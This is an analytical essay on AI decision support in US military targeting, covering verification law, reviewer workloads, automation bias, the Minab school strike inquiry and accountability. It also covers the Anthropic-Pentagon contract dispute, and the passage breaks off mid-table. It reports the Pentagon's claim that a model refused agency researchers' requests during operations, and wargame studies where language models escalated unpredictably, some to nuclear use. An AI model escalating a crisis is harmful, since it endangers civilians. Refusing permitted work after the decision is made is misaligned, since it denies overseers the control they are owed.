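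Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Britain and nearly all the other NATO members are parties to the protocol.

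These duties apply however a target got onto the list, and no treaty specifies how long a check should take. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so a crew under missile attack may do less checking than a staff planning to hit a warehouse next week. A headquarters that sets itself a goal of 1,000 strikes a day has created its own shortage of time, and it is hard to see why that should excuse a shorter check. The military value of speed is a good argument for acting quickly against a mobile launcher that will drive away, but a poor one for rushing the check on a warehouse.

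In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators got a requirement for human verification of AI-selected targets removed from draft UN rules on autonomous weapons, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The change matters less than it first appears to, because attackers still have the older duty to verify targets. However, the deleted clause would have settled that a person has to do it.

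### Why decision support falls through the gap

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and the software that finds and ranks targets does not count as one. When Maven proposes a building and a commander approves it, an operator has selected the target, so the missile is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and exempt from senior review. The strictest checks therefore apply to the last step, where the machine may only be steering, while a program that cut thousands of possible targets to a list of 50 goes without that review.

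A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon write rules for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including planning and the choice of weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". He said planners used to propose one way of hitting one target, and now ask the software what to attack and with what. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the rules as the tools improved.

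CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead, because people routinely mix up the existing categories. Calling the software a weapon would bring it under senior review, but if officials had to review every version of a model that changes monthly, they would either stop the updates or sign without reading. It would be more practical to review each use, such as proposing targets for attack, and to set conditions that every later version must meet.

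The Senate committee's version of the bill sets some suitable conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record its target data and logic. The bill would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets. The committee assigns much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. In mid-November, Congress had not yet agreed on a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

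For now, decision support falls mainly under less binding guidance, such as the Pentagon's 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's October review of how officials follow it, told KJZZ that the document is a memo, not a department instruction. Four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their requirements did not match the memorandum's principles.

The Pentagon's own plans may widen the gap. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision of the joint targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be accurate, since the official was describing current systems. But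 the department can change a statement to a reporter more easily than a directive.

### How long a check takes

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets a day. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours of work, or about 21 people on 12-hour shifts with no breaks. Five reviewers on the same shifts would have only 3.6 minutes for each proposal. In that time a person can look at the picture and read the label, but probably can't find out when a satellite last photographed the building or who uses it now.

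If 5% of 1,000 proposed targets a day are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 25 wrong targets a day get through. Both percentages are invented, and they can change together. For example, a lower error rate would not reduce the number of wrong targets that get through if reviewers also caught a small enough share of the errors.

| Proposals a day | Wrong | Reviewers catch | Wrong ones that pass |
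|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% (50) | 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1% (10) | 10% | 9 |
| 5,000 | 1% (50) | 10% | 45 |

In the second row, better software has made the reviewers careless, but fewer errors pass than before. In the third row, the headquarters uses the better software to process five times as many targets and ends up worse off than at the start. A legislator who hears that a new model makes fewer mistakes should therefore also ask how many more proposals it makes.

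By the same calculation, the campaign against Iran would have needed fewer reviewers. Staff could review planned targets weeks ahead, and the roughly 105 "dynamic" targets a day would have taken about 26 hours to review at 15 minutes each, or the work of three people. A lack of staff is therefore a weak reason to skip the check on urgent targets. Two harder problems are that a launcher may move within those 15 minutes and that targets tend to arrive in bursts. If 30 of the day's targets appear in the same hour, reviewing them within that hour takes eight people.

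### Whether people notice a wrong suggestion

The worry about short reviews is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they have good reason to trust.

People have died both when operators trusted a system that was wrong and when they disregarded one that was right. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that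 the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

The largest experiment on the subject is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person did a military target identification task, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Switching from a right answer to an algorithm's wrong one is a direct sign of automation bias, and rejecting its correct advice can be a sign of algorithm aversion.

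In the study, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a one-hour introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers by giving them confidence before they know how the software fails.

Kahn and her co-authors then ran the same experiment on future officers at West Point. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets emailed by their course director completed it for a tiny course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the nine-country sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to both errors and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, particularly because the researchers had thought it equally plausible that military habits would make cadets trust machines too much.

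The result may not carry over to a targeting staff. The comparison group came from nine countries and answered at least a year earlier, so nationality and the spread of chatbots could explain some of the difference. The paper also says that it cannot prove that training caused the difference. A typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes with no lives at stake, while an analyst may be in the tenth hour of a shift with a commander waiting. Studies of serving officers using live targeting software would settle much more, but the paper describes behavioural research in military settings as limited.

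Kahn and colleagues also cite a review from outside the military, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who have seen 200 correct labels in a row have little reason to check the next one closely. As the models improve, a headquarters will therefore need to work harder to keep its reviewers alert.

### The case for letting software do more of the checking

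Critics of these worries can argue that unaided human judgement is a low standard. Staff made mistakes when tired and rushed long before Maven, and the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust its equipment. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump makes a related claim that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

In DASH 3, a later trial in the series that gave staff about 300 machine solutions for each problem, the Air Force reported that software produced plans up to 90% faster than people, who took around 19 minutes. It rated 97% of the best tool's plans as workable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans.

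The gap is large, but 97% is the score of the best tool, not the average, and the Air Force ran the trial as part of a programme to develop such tools. The rating also covers only the way of attacking, not the evidence about the target, so a workable plan can still aim at the wrong building. In 2025, Robert Claude, a Space Force general, described an earlier experiment in which AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's plans were not viable, for instance because they used the wrong sensor for the weather, which is a hard mistake for a hurried reviewer to spot.

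Software may be better suited to checking targets than to proposing them. A program can compare every building on a target list with the newest satellite image, flag entries that nobody has reviewed for years and measure the distance to the nearest school, as consistently for the 900th entry as for the first. Such a check might have caught the outdated entry that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab. If a program independently caught half of the 25 errors that get past the human reviewers in the first example, 12 or 13 would remain, and the headquarters would need extra reviewers only for the flagged cases.

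Checks on proposed targets need to be independent, because a checker that uses the same outdated database as the program that suggested them will usually approve the same mistakes.

### Simulated crises and escalation

A wrong choice can also start or widen a war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

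Those models are now very old. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. That finding is the most worrying for anyone who wants faster decisions, although it comes from a handful of games.

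The 95% figure is not a forecast. The models acted as heads of state, with nobody to overrule them, in a game about nuclear confrontation that they could win or lose. A real staff has rules of engagement, lawyers, allies and political leaders who will have to live with the result. The models may also have been playing a part, since their training data includes plenty of Cold War strategy and fiction.

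Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate teams of players in the same game. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes in the set-up altered their choices. The models' simulated debates also had hardly any of the disagreement that makes a human team reconsider.

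The finding about harmony probably applies to real staffs better than the nuclear strikes do. An assistant can escalate a crisis without launching anything. If all three options it gives a commander are strikes, waiting or sending a warning may never come up. Staff can test for this in advance by running the assistant through past crises and counting how often its options include a smaller response or no response.

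Gallego warned Hegseth that adversaries might trick hastily fielded systems into hitting allies or civilians, so that a host country closes its bases to American forces. One such strike would help the enemy more than shooting down a few aircraft.

### Building the check into the work

Headquarters can keep human review meaningful by letting the reviewers set the pace. Eight reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, can spend 15 minutes on each of 384 proposals a day. When more arrive, the extra ones should wait in order of importance, and nobody should shorten reviews to clear the queue. A commander needs the power to make exceptions for an incoming attack or a launcher about to fire, and should record each one. Some valid targets will escape during the wait, and the commander can defend that more easily after accepting the risk in advance.

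Each proposal should come with its evidence. The software can show the image it used, the date of the image, when a person last reviewed the entry, and any evidence against the proposal, even when the model's reasoning is hidden. Clark said that human planning groups have checks built in, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. That is a fair description of a language model's internal workings, and asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because it can write a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. For the riskiest targets, reviewers should record their own identification before they see the machine's, as in the cadets' experiment, so that the suggestion does not shape their first look.

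A second source helps only if it could contradict the first. Two analysts looking at the same old photograph count as one source, but a photograph and a recent intercepted signal count as two. Staff will not always get two sources in time, so a headquarters should decide beforehand which targets require them. A building near a school clearly needs two sources if it will still be standing tomorrow, but a launcher in open desert with a missile raised probably doesn't.

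A commander can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors among the proposals they review. Suppose the headquarters adds 20 deliberately wrong proposals to each day's 1,000, which increases the work by 2%. After ten days it has 200 results and can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch to within about seven percentage points. It can also set a trigger, such as cutting the next day's pace if reviewers catch fewer than 12 of the 20. A team that catches 80% of errors would set off this trigger about one day in a hundred, and a team that catches half would do so about three days in four. The software must block planted targets from ever reaching a weapon and show reviewers which proposals were planted right after they review them, so that nobody mistakes a real target for a test.

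Finally, any reviewer should be able to stop a single proposal without asking permission, and the watch officer should be able to suspend a whole category, such as every vehicle the software has labelled since its last update. Commanders must not punish people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or people will no longer make them. The law already requires commanders to cancel an attack when they learn that the target is civilian, but some missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The screen should therefore show how much time is left to stop the attack.

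## Establishing responsibility after a wrong strike

After a strike on the wrong building, an inquiry has to find out what went wrong and who should be held responsible. The best-documented recent case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Even there the record is thin, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation and much of the inside information comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

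### What is known about Minab

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts range from 156 to 182. The administration has not formally accepted blame, and President Trump at first said Iran was responsible. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site.

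The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. A fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed a sports field and pink and blue walls, according to The New York Times (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless sent Central Command a code that labelled the school a military target. This fits a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion, reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, that the building was the intended point of impact. The missile therefore probably worked as designed, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

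The software's role is less clear. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, or that the language model inside it proposed the school as a target.

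CNN's sources gave a different explanation, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn that entries needed re-verification, and that commanders in a hurry set the warnings aside. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the staff were looking at another. But Bloomberg's account points to reviewers who trusted the software to make a check that it did not make, while CNN's points to senior officers who went ahead despite a warning.

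### The records an inquiry needs

A log of the alerts would show which account is right. An investigator needs that log and several other records, and most of them lose their value if someone replaces the software or corrects the data before saving a copy.

| Question | Record that must exist | What a later change can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| What did the weapon hit? | Aim point, images of the impact, fragments, and a damage report that does not rely on the targeting software | Little, if someone collects the evidence quickly |
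| What put the target on the list? | The entry as it stood that day, with its sources, dates and every edit | A corrected entry hides the error |
| Which software handled it? | The version of each model, its settings, the request, the documents it searched and its answer | Nobody can repeat the request on a model that the supplier has withdrawn |
| Had anyone tested that version? | The test results and any signed waiver | Results for a newer version don't apply to the old one |
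| What did the screen show? | A copy of each reviewer's screen, with the alerts and clicks | A newer version may show warnings the reviewer never saw |
| Who approved the strike? | Names, times, legal advice and the stated degree of certainty | Memories fade and staff move on, so an unrecorded phone call is soon lost |
| What did other offices know? | Copies of the other databases, and a list of which ones were connected | Once officials link two databases, a search will find notes that planners could not have found |

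Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, investigators judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. That standard is awkward to apply in Minab. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main entry. The analyst's note was hardly available to a commander in 2026, though the US government had held it for seven years.

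Software changes have already made the third and fifth questions harder to answer. Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and the tools have found some anomalies, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. An investigator who opened the school's entry in the current version might see a warning that did not exist in February. Removing Claude from Maven would also make it harder to rerun a request made during the war. Even the same model can give a different answer on a second run, so the saved answer is the evidence of what the system produced, and reruns only show how typical that answer was.

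Storage limits are a poor reason not to keep these records. If each proposal's file takes 10 megabytes, 1,000 proposals a day for the 38 days of the campaign would total 380 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Poor records were also a problem before AI. In 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general found Central Command's civilian casualty files so incomplete that the command could not show that its units had followed policy (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The 2026 report found that the Joint Staff had not set standard levels of confidence for identifying a target. So even if an approving officer recorded being "confident", an investigator would have no common standard to compare that with. The Joint Staff also left out the required minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer.

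### What a full inquiry yields

The military opened a formal investigation of the Minab strike in March and planned to interview everyone from the planners to the crews who fired, according to Michigan Public (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on (story carried by the Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

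The Army moved faster on a case from the next day of the war, when an Iranian drone killed six American reservists in Kuwait. By mid-November it had produced a report of nearly 400 pages and briefed at least three of the families. That report is not public either, though CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a redacted copy. The report concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths, but a surviving officer complained to Congress that leaders had ignored warnings. The people most affected may doubt even a finished inquiry, especially when the service is investigating itself.

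An inquiry can establish much more, as an older strike shows. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The following April, Central Command published a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages that reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute. The crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing on protected sites, and their data link had failed. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they chose a nearby building that matched a verbal description of the target. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

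The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted nobody, because it found that none of them had known the building was a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry and did not get one. Still, outsiders could see where each error occurred and argue about whether the punishments were enough. They can't do that for Minab, where information recorded in one system also failed to reach the people making decisions in another.

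### Who can be answerable

Operators and analysts answer for their own conduct. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, whether negligent or deliberate. Responsibility depends heavily on what the screen showed, so an analyst who dismissed a warning about a ten-year-old entry has more to explain than one whose screen gave no date.

A commander answers first for the decision to attack, including whether the staff took the feasible precautions that the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the staff did not take them. Whether the checks were feasible depends partly on how long they would have taken. Suppose 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried an alert. Rechecking each for 15 minutes would take 150 hours, or 13 people working one 12-hour shift. Planners have time for that when the target is a fixed building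 on a list they prepared in advance. According to CNN, however, analysts refreshed mobile and more threatening sites first, which is sensible if someone finishes the list before the first strike.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also liable for war crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

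An official who waived a test is answerable for that decision if the test would probably have revealed the fault. The case would usually be administrative, and without a signed waiver there may be no case. Nobody has reported a waived test in the Minab case. An official who sets the pace of a campaign can be answerable on similar grounds. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finish the target list.

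Suppliers answer mainly to the government, through their contracts, and victims have little chance of suing them in an American court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a product's design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about. An inquiry should therefore ask for Palantir's contract and any warnings it gave about old data. The company's statement about intelligence deficiencies would carry more weight if the contract made someone else responsible for checking the intelligence.

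The state is answerable even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable for compensation when they break the rules of land warfare. This is hard to enforce because foreign victims can rarely sue a government over its conduct in war. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and a second site in Lamerd. That standard of proof is much lower than a criminal court's, and the report isn't binding. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

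### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that AI can cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004) coined the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control it. He argued that if a machine's behaviour depends on what it learned after leaving the factory, neither the maker nor the user has enough control to deserve blame.

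In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. He rejected all three, because the programmer may have warned that the machine was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

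The usual reply is that commanders already answer for soldiers, who are also unpredictable. A commander who sends out a system without knowing how it behaves has taken a risk and can be blamed for it. This argument is persuasive ethically but weaker legally. Command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and a program cannot commit one because it has no intentions. An analyst who makes an honest mistake has generally not committed one either. The argument is stronger if it relies on the commander's own duty to verify the target, which does not depend on a subordinate's crime.

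Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In targeting, that person would probably be a junior reviewer with a few minutes for each proposal. Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. That would compensate families sooner, but a state that can just pay may have less reason to find out what happened.

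The Minab strike gives little support to the claim that nobody can be blamed. Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, and here people approved the target. Officials described a series of preventable lapses, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and every reported lapse was a human one that could be traced through records. The case better fits an old problem, in which many people each contribute a little and can blame the others. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards, but that relying on outdated imagery was common. If so, punishing only the last person to approve the target would not fix the cause.

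The case does seem to include one gap in responsibility. If staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence and Palantir had no duty to make it do so, nobody was responsible for that check. A department can prevent this by assigning each check to a named person before a system enters service.

### What happened to the civilian-protection offices

Until 2025 the Pentagon had staff whose job included catching such errors. According to Just Security, Congress required a policy on civilian harm in 2018, and the department adopted an action plan in 2022 after reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan, which had 133 actions, put civilian-harm staff in the regional commands, where some acted as a "red team" that questioned proposed strikes. It also led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research.

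In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut the programme by 65%, reduce it to a small office in Washington or eliminate it. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut much more than the commanders wanted, from just under 200 staff to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people, but it had one when the Iran war began. Commanders later refilled a handful of its posts for the campaign.

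Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's leadership called the programme redundant, but Central Command told Hegseth's staff that it made its forces more precise and more lethal. One could reasonably argue that the programme was redundant because commanders, lawyers and targeting staff already have a legal duty to protect civilians, and a separate office may lead them to treat that duty as someone else's job. The commanders who would have had to absorb the work did not make that argument.

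The inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by its September 2025 deadline. The cuts were only part of the reason, as slow hiring and weak direction had held the programme back before 2025. Still, most objectives were at least half complete when officials proposed the cuts in February 2025, and work then stalled or went backwards. The Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm, which testers had found unusable but which the centre needed for three of its nine legal purposes. The Intercept (2026) reported that on the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

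Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department was obeying the law, had appointed the required senior official and still had full-time staff at the centre. He saw no need for a compliance plan and said a review of the wider policy would finish by 31 December 2026. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it. A former head of harm assessment at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash".

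It is not clear that the cuts caused the Minab strike. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site beforehand. A full team might have caught the error, because its work included mapping where civilians were, but it might also have missed the school among 1,000 targets, as other reviewers did over several years. The programme was also shrinking during the Yemen campaign of spring 2025, in which American strikes killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, but that does not prove a connection.

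In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring about 35% of the programme, or 70 full-time posts, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported him, according to ProPublica. Hegseth does not appear to have announced a decision. The proposal would restore staff to investigate civilian deaths and handle payments to those harmed, but ProPublica's account does not mention the unfinished database where they would have kept their records.

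## Overseeing the loop in peacetime

An investigator can use only the records and staff that existed when a strike happened, so Congress and the public should check on both before a war. They can do so through the budget, GAO's audits, the inspector general's evaluations, reports required by law, and lists of where the department uses AI.

### What auditors and legislators can see

A budget line like the one planned for Maven lets Congress refuse money to a programme by name. It helps less with projects that draw on the Joint Acceleration Reserve, because Congress may have approved that money for something else.

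GAO can examine a programme from the inside. Oliverio reports that GAO found, in its October review of responsible AI, that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The responsible AI working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because the staff who organised it had other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that colleagues could have helped them solve.

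Six of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their teams had found risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ. The survey shows that some teams will report such risks to an auditor, but not how common the risks are, because GAO selected the ten projects from the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

Audits are slow, however. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) traces the review to a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, so Congress waited about two years for an answer. In that time, a headquarters that followed Hegseth's 30-day timetable could change its language model two dozen times.

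GAO also cannot force anyone to act. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was reorganising. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations. One is that the department choose someone to identify its AI workforce and set a timeline for doing so. Until that happens, outsiders will have trouble checking the Navy's promise to double its specialists.

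A recommendation can lose its effect even after the Pentagon carries it out. In 2022, GAO called for a fuller AI strategy. The Pentagon published one in 2023 that covered governance and monitoring, and GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented". Hegseth's memorandum has probably since displaced parts of that strategy, but the recommendation is still closed.

The DoD Inspector General narrowed its evaluation of the AI office in 2024. Staff had planned to cover both the office's policies and the products it bought and developed, but they found that governance needed action and limited the evaluation to strategy and policy.

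Duties that Congress writes into law are harder to avoid than those set only by memorandum. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, discusses the binding AI requirements of the fiscal 2026 defence act together with Hegseth's demand for wartime speed, because programme managers have to satisfy both. The Barrier Removal Board could drop the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which exist only in a memorandum, but it could not drop a duty under the act.

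Published lists of military AI uses would greatly help outsiders with oversight. A 2025 White House memorandum requires civilian agencies to publish such a list every year but exempts the Pentagon. DefenseScoop reports that the Navy must turn its inventory into an official registry by 31 December and will rank the uses by feasibility, impact and alignment. Risk is not among those criteria. An unclassified version could list the office in charge of each use, the date of its last test and whether the software proposes targets, without revealing how any system works.

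### The AI War Council

Cao told the Navy to set up an AI War Council by the same date. The council will rank uses of AI, align resources and "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. As of early December, the Navy does not appear to have announced the council's creation or its members.

There is a good case for settling such changes early. In the first week of a war, the officials who can approve them will have little time to read a draft, and a ship under jamming may be unable to ask for approval. In peacetime, lawyers can object, allies can explain what they would do with the data, and a fleet can rehearse the new rules in an exercise. A written list of changes also restrains commanders who might otherwise improvise exceptions.

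The danger is that the exceptions will come to apply all the time. That depends largely on what counts as wartime, which the published accounts of the strategy do not define. The United States last formally declared war in 1942, so a declaration would be a poor trigger. If any fighting counts, the Navy would already have met the condition this year. The strategy also tells officials to treat risk as if the country were already at war, in a passage The Decoder discusses alongside the council.

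Temporary powers are easy to renew. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his successors were still extending it more than 20 years later, even though a 1976 law requires Congress to reconsider each emergency every six months.

Some of the council's exceptions would be much easier to reverse than others. The Navy can take a model off its ships the day a war ends, but it cannot take back drone tracks that an ally has copied or make a fact secret again after thousands of people have read it. The council should therefore keep exceptions for sharing and classification narrow and name the exact data they cover, for example a drone's track but not the radar's detection range. It can be more generous with software for maintenance or supply. Because withdrawing a model does not undo a strike, it should not be as generous with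 software that proposes targets.

A short charter could deal with most of these problems. It would name the official who can switch on an exception and the event that allows it. Each exception would end after 60 days unless that official signed a new justification, and the congressional defence committees would receive a list of exceptions. The Navy could also count how many days each exception was in force. An exception that applied for more than half the year would have become the ordinary rule, and the Navy should adopt it openly or drop it.

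Outsiders probably won't be able to observe the War Council's work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory panels to hold public meetings and open their records, but it does not cover panels made up entirely of federal officials, and the council may well be one.

A current lawsuit is testing how much the act can do in a case where it might apply. In September, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology co-led by Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November. Three weeks later, a federal judge called the committee's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order does not make the records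 public, and the case continues.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that build it. Hegseth set out to remove these limits in the Department of War's January memorandum. He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people. He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research on reliability. He also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind, because the government can buy records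 of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic applied its limits through contract terms and safeguards in the model, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). More than 100 Google workers asked Google for similar limits.

The model's safeguards help explain the Pentagon's objection, because a model may refuse a request in the middle of an operation, while lawyers can argue about a contract later. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department told the court that such a refusal could cost lives. It cited a case in which the model would not answer questions from one agency's researchers, and a comment by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of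 use. Amodei had written that the company "never raised objections to particular military operations". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Anthropic made its comment after his statement or about a hypothetical case. He does agree with the Pentagon that the government, not a company, makes military decisions.

Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and signed the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the laws, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) covers how the courts differed on Hegseth's motive.

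| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
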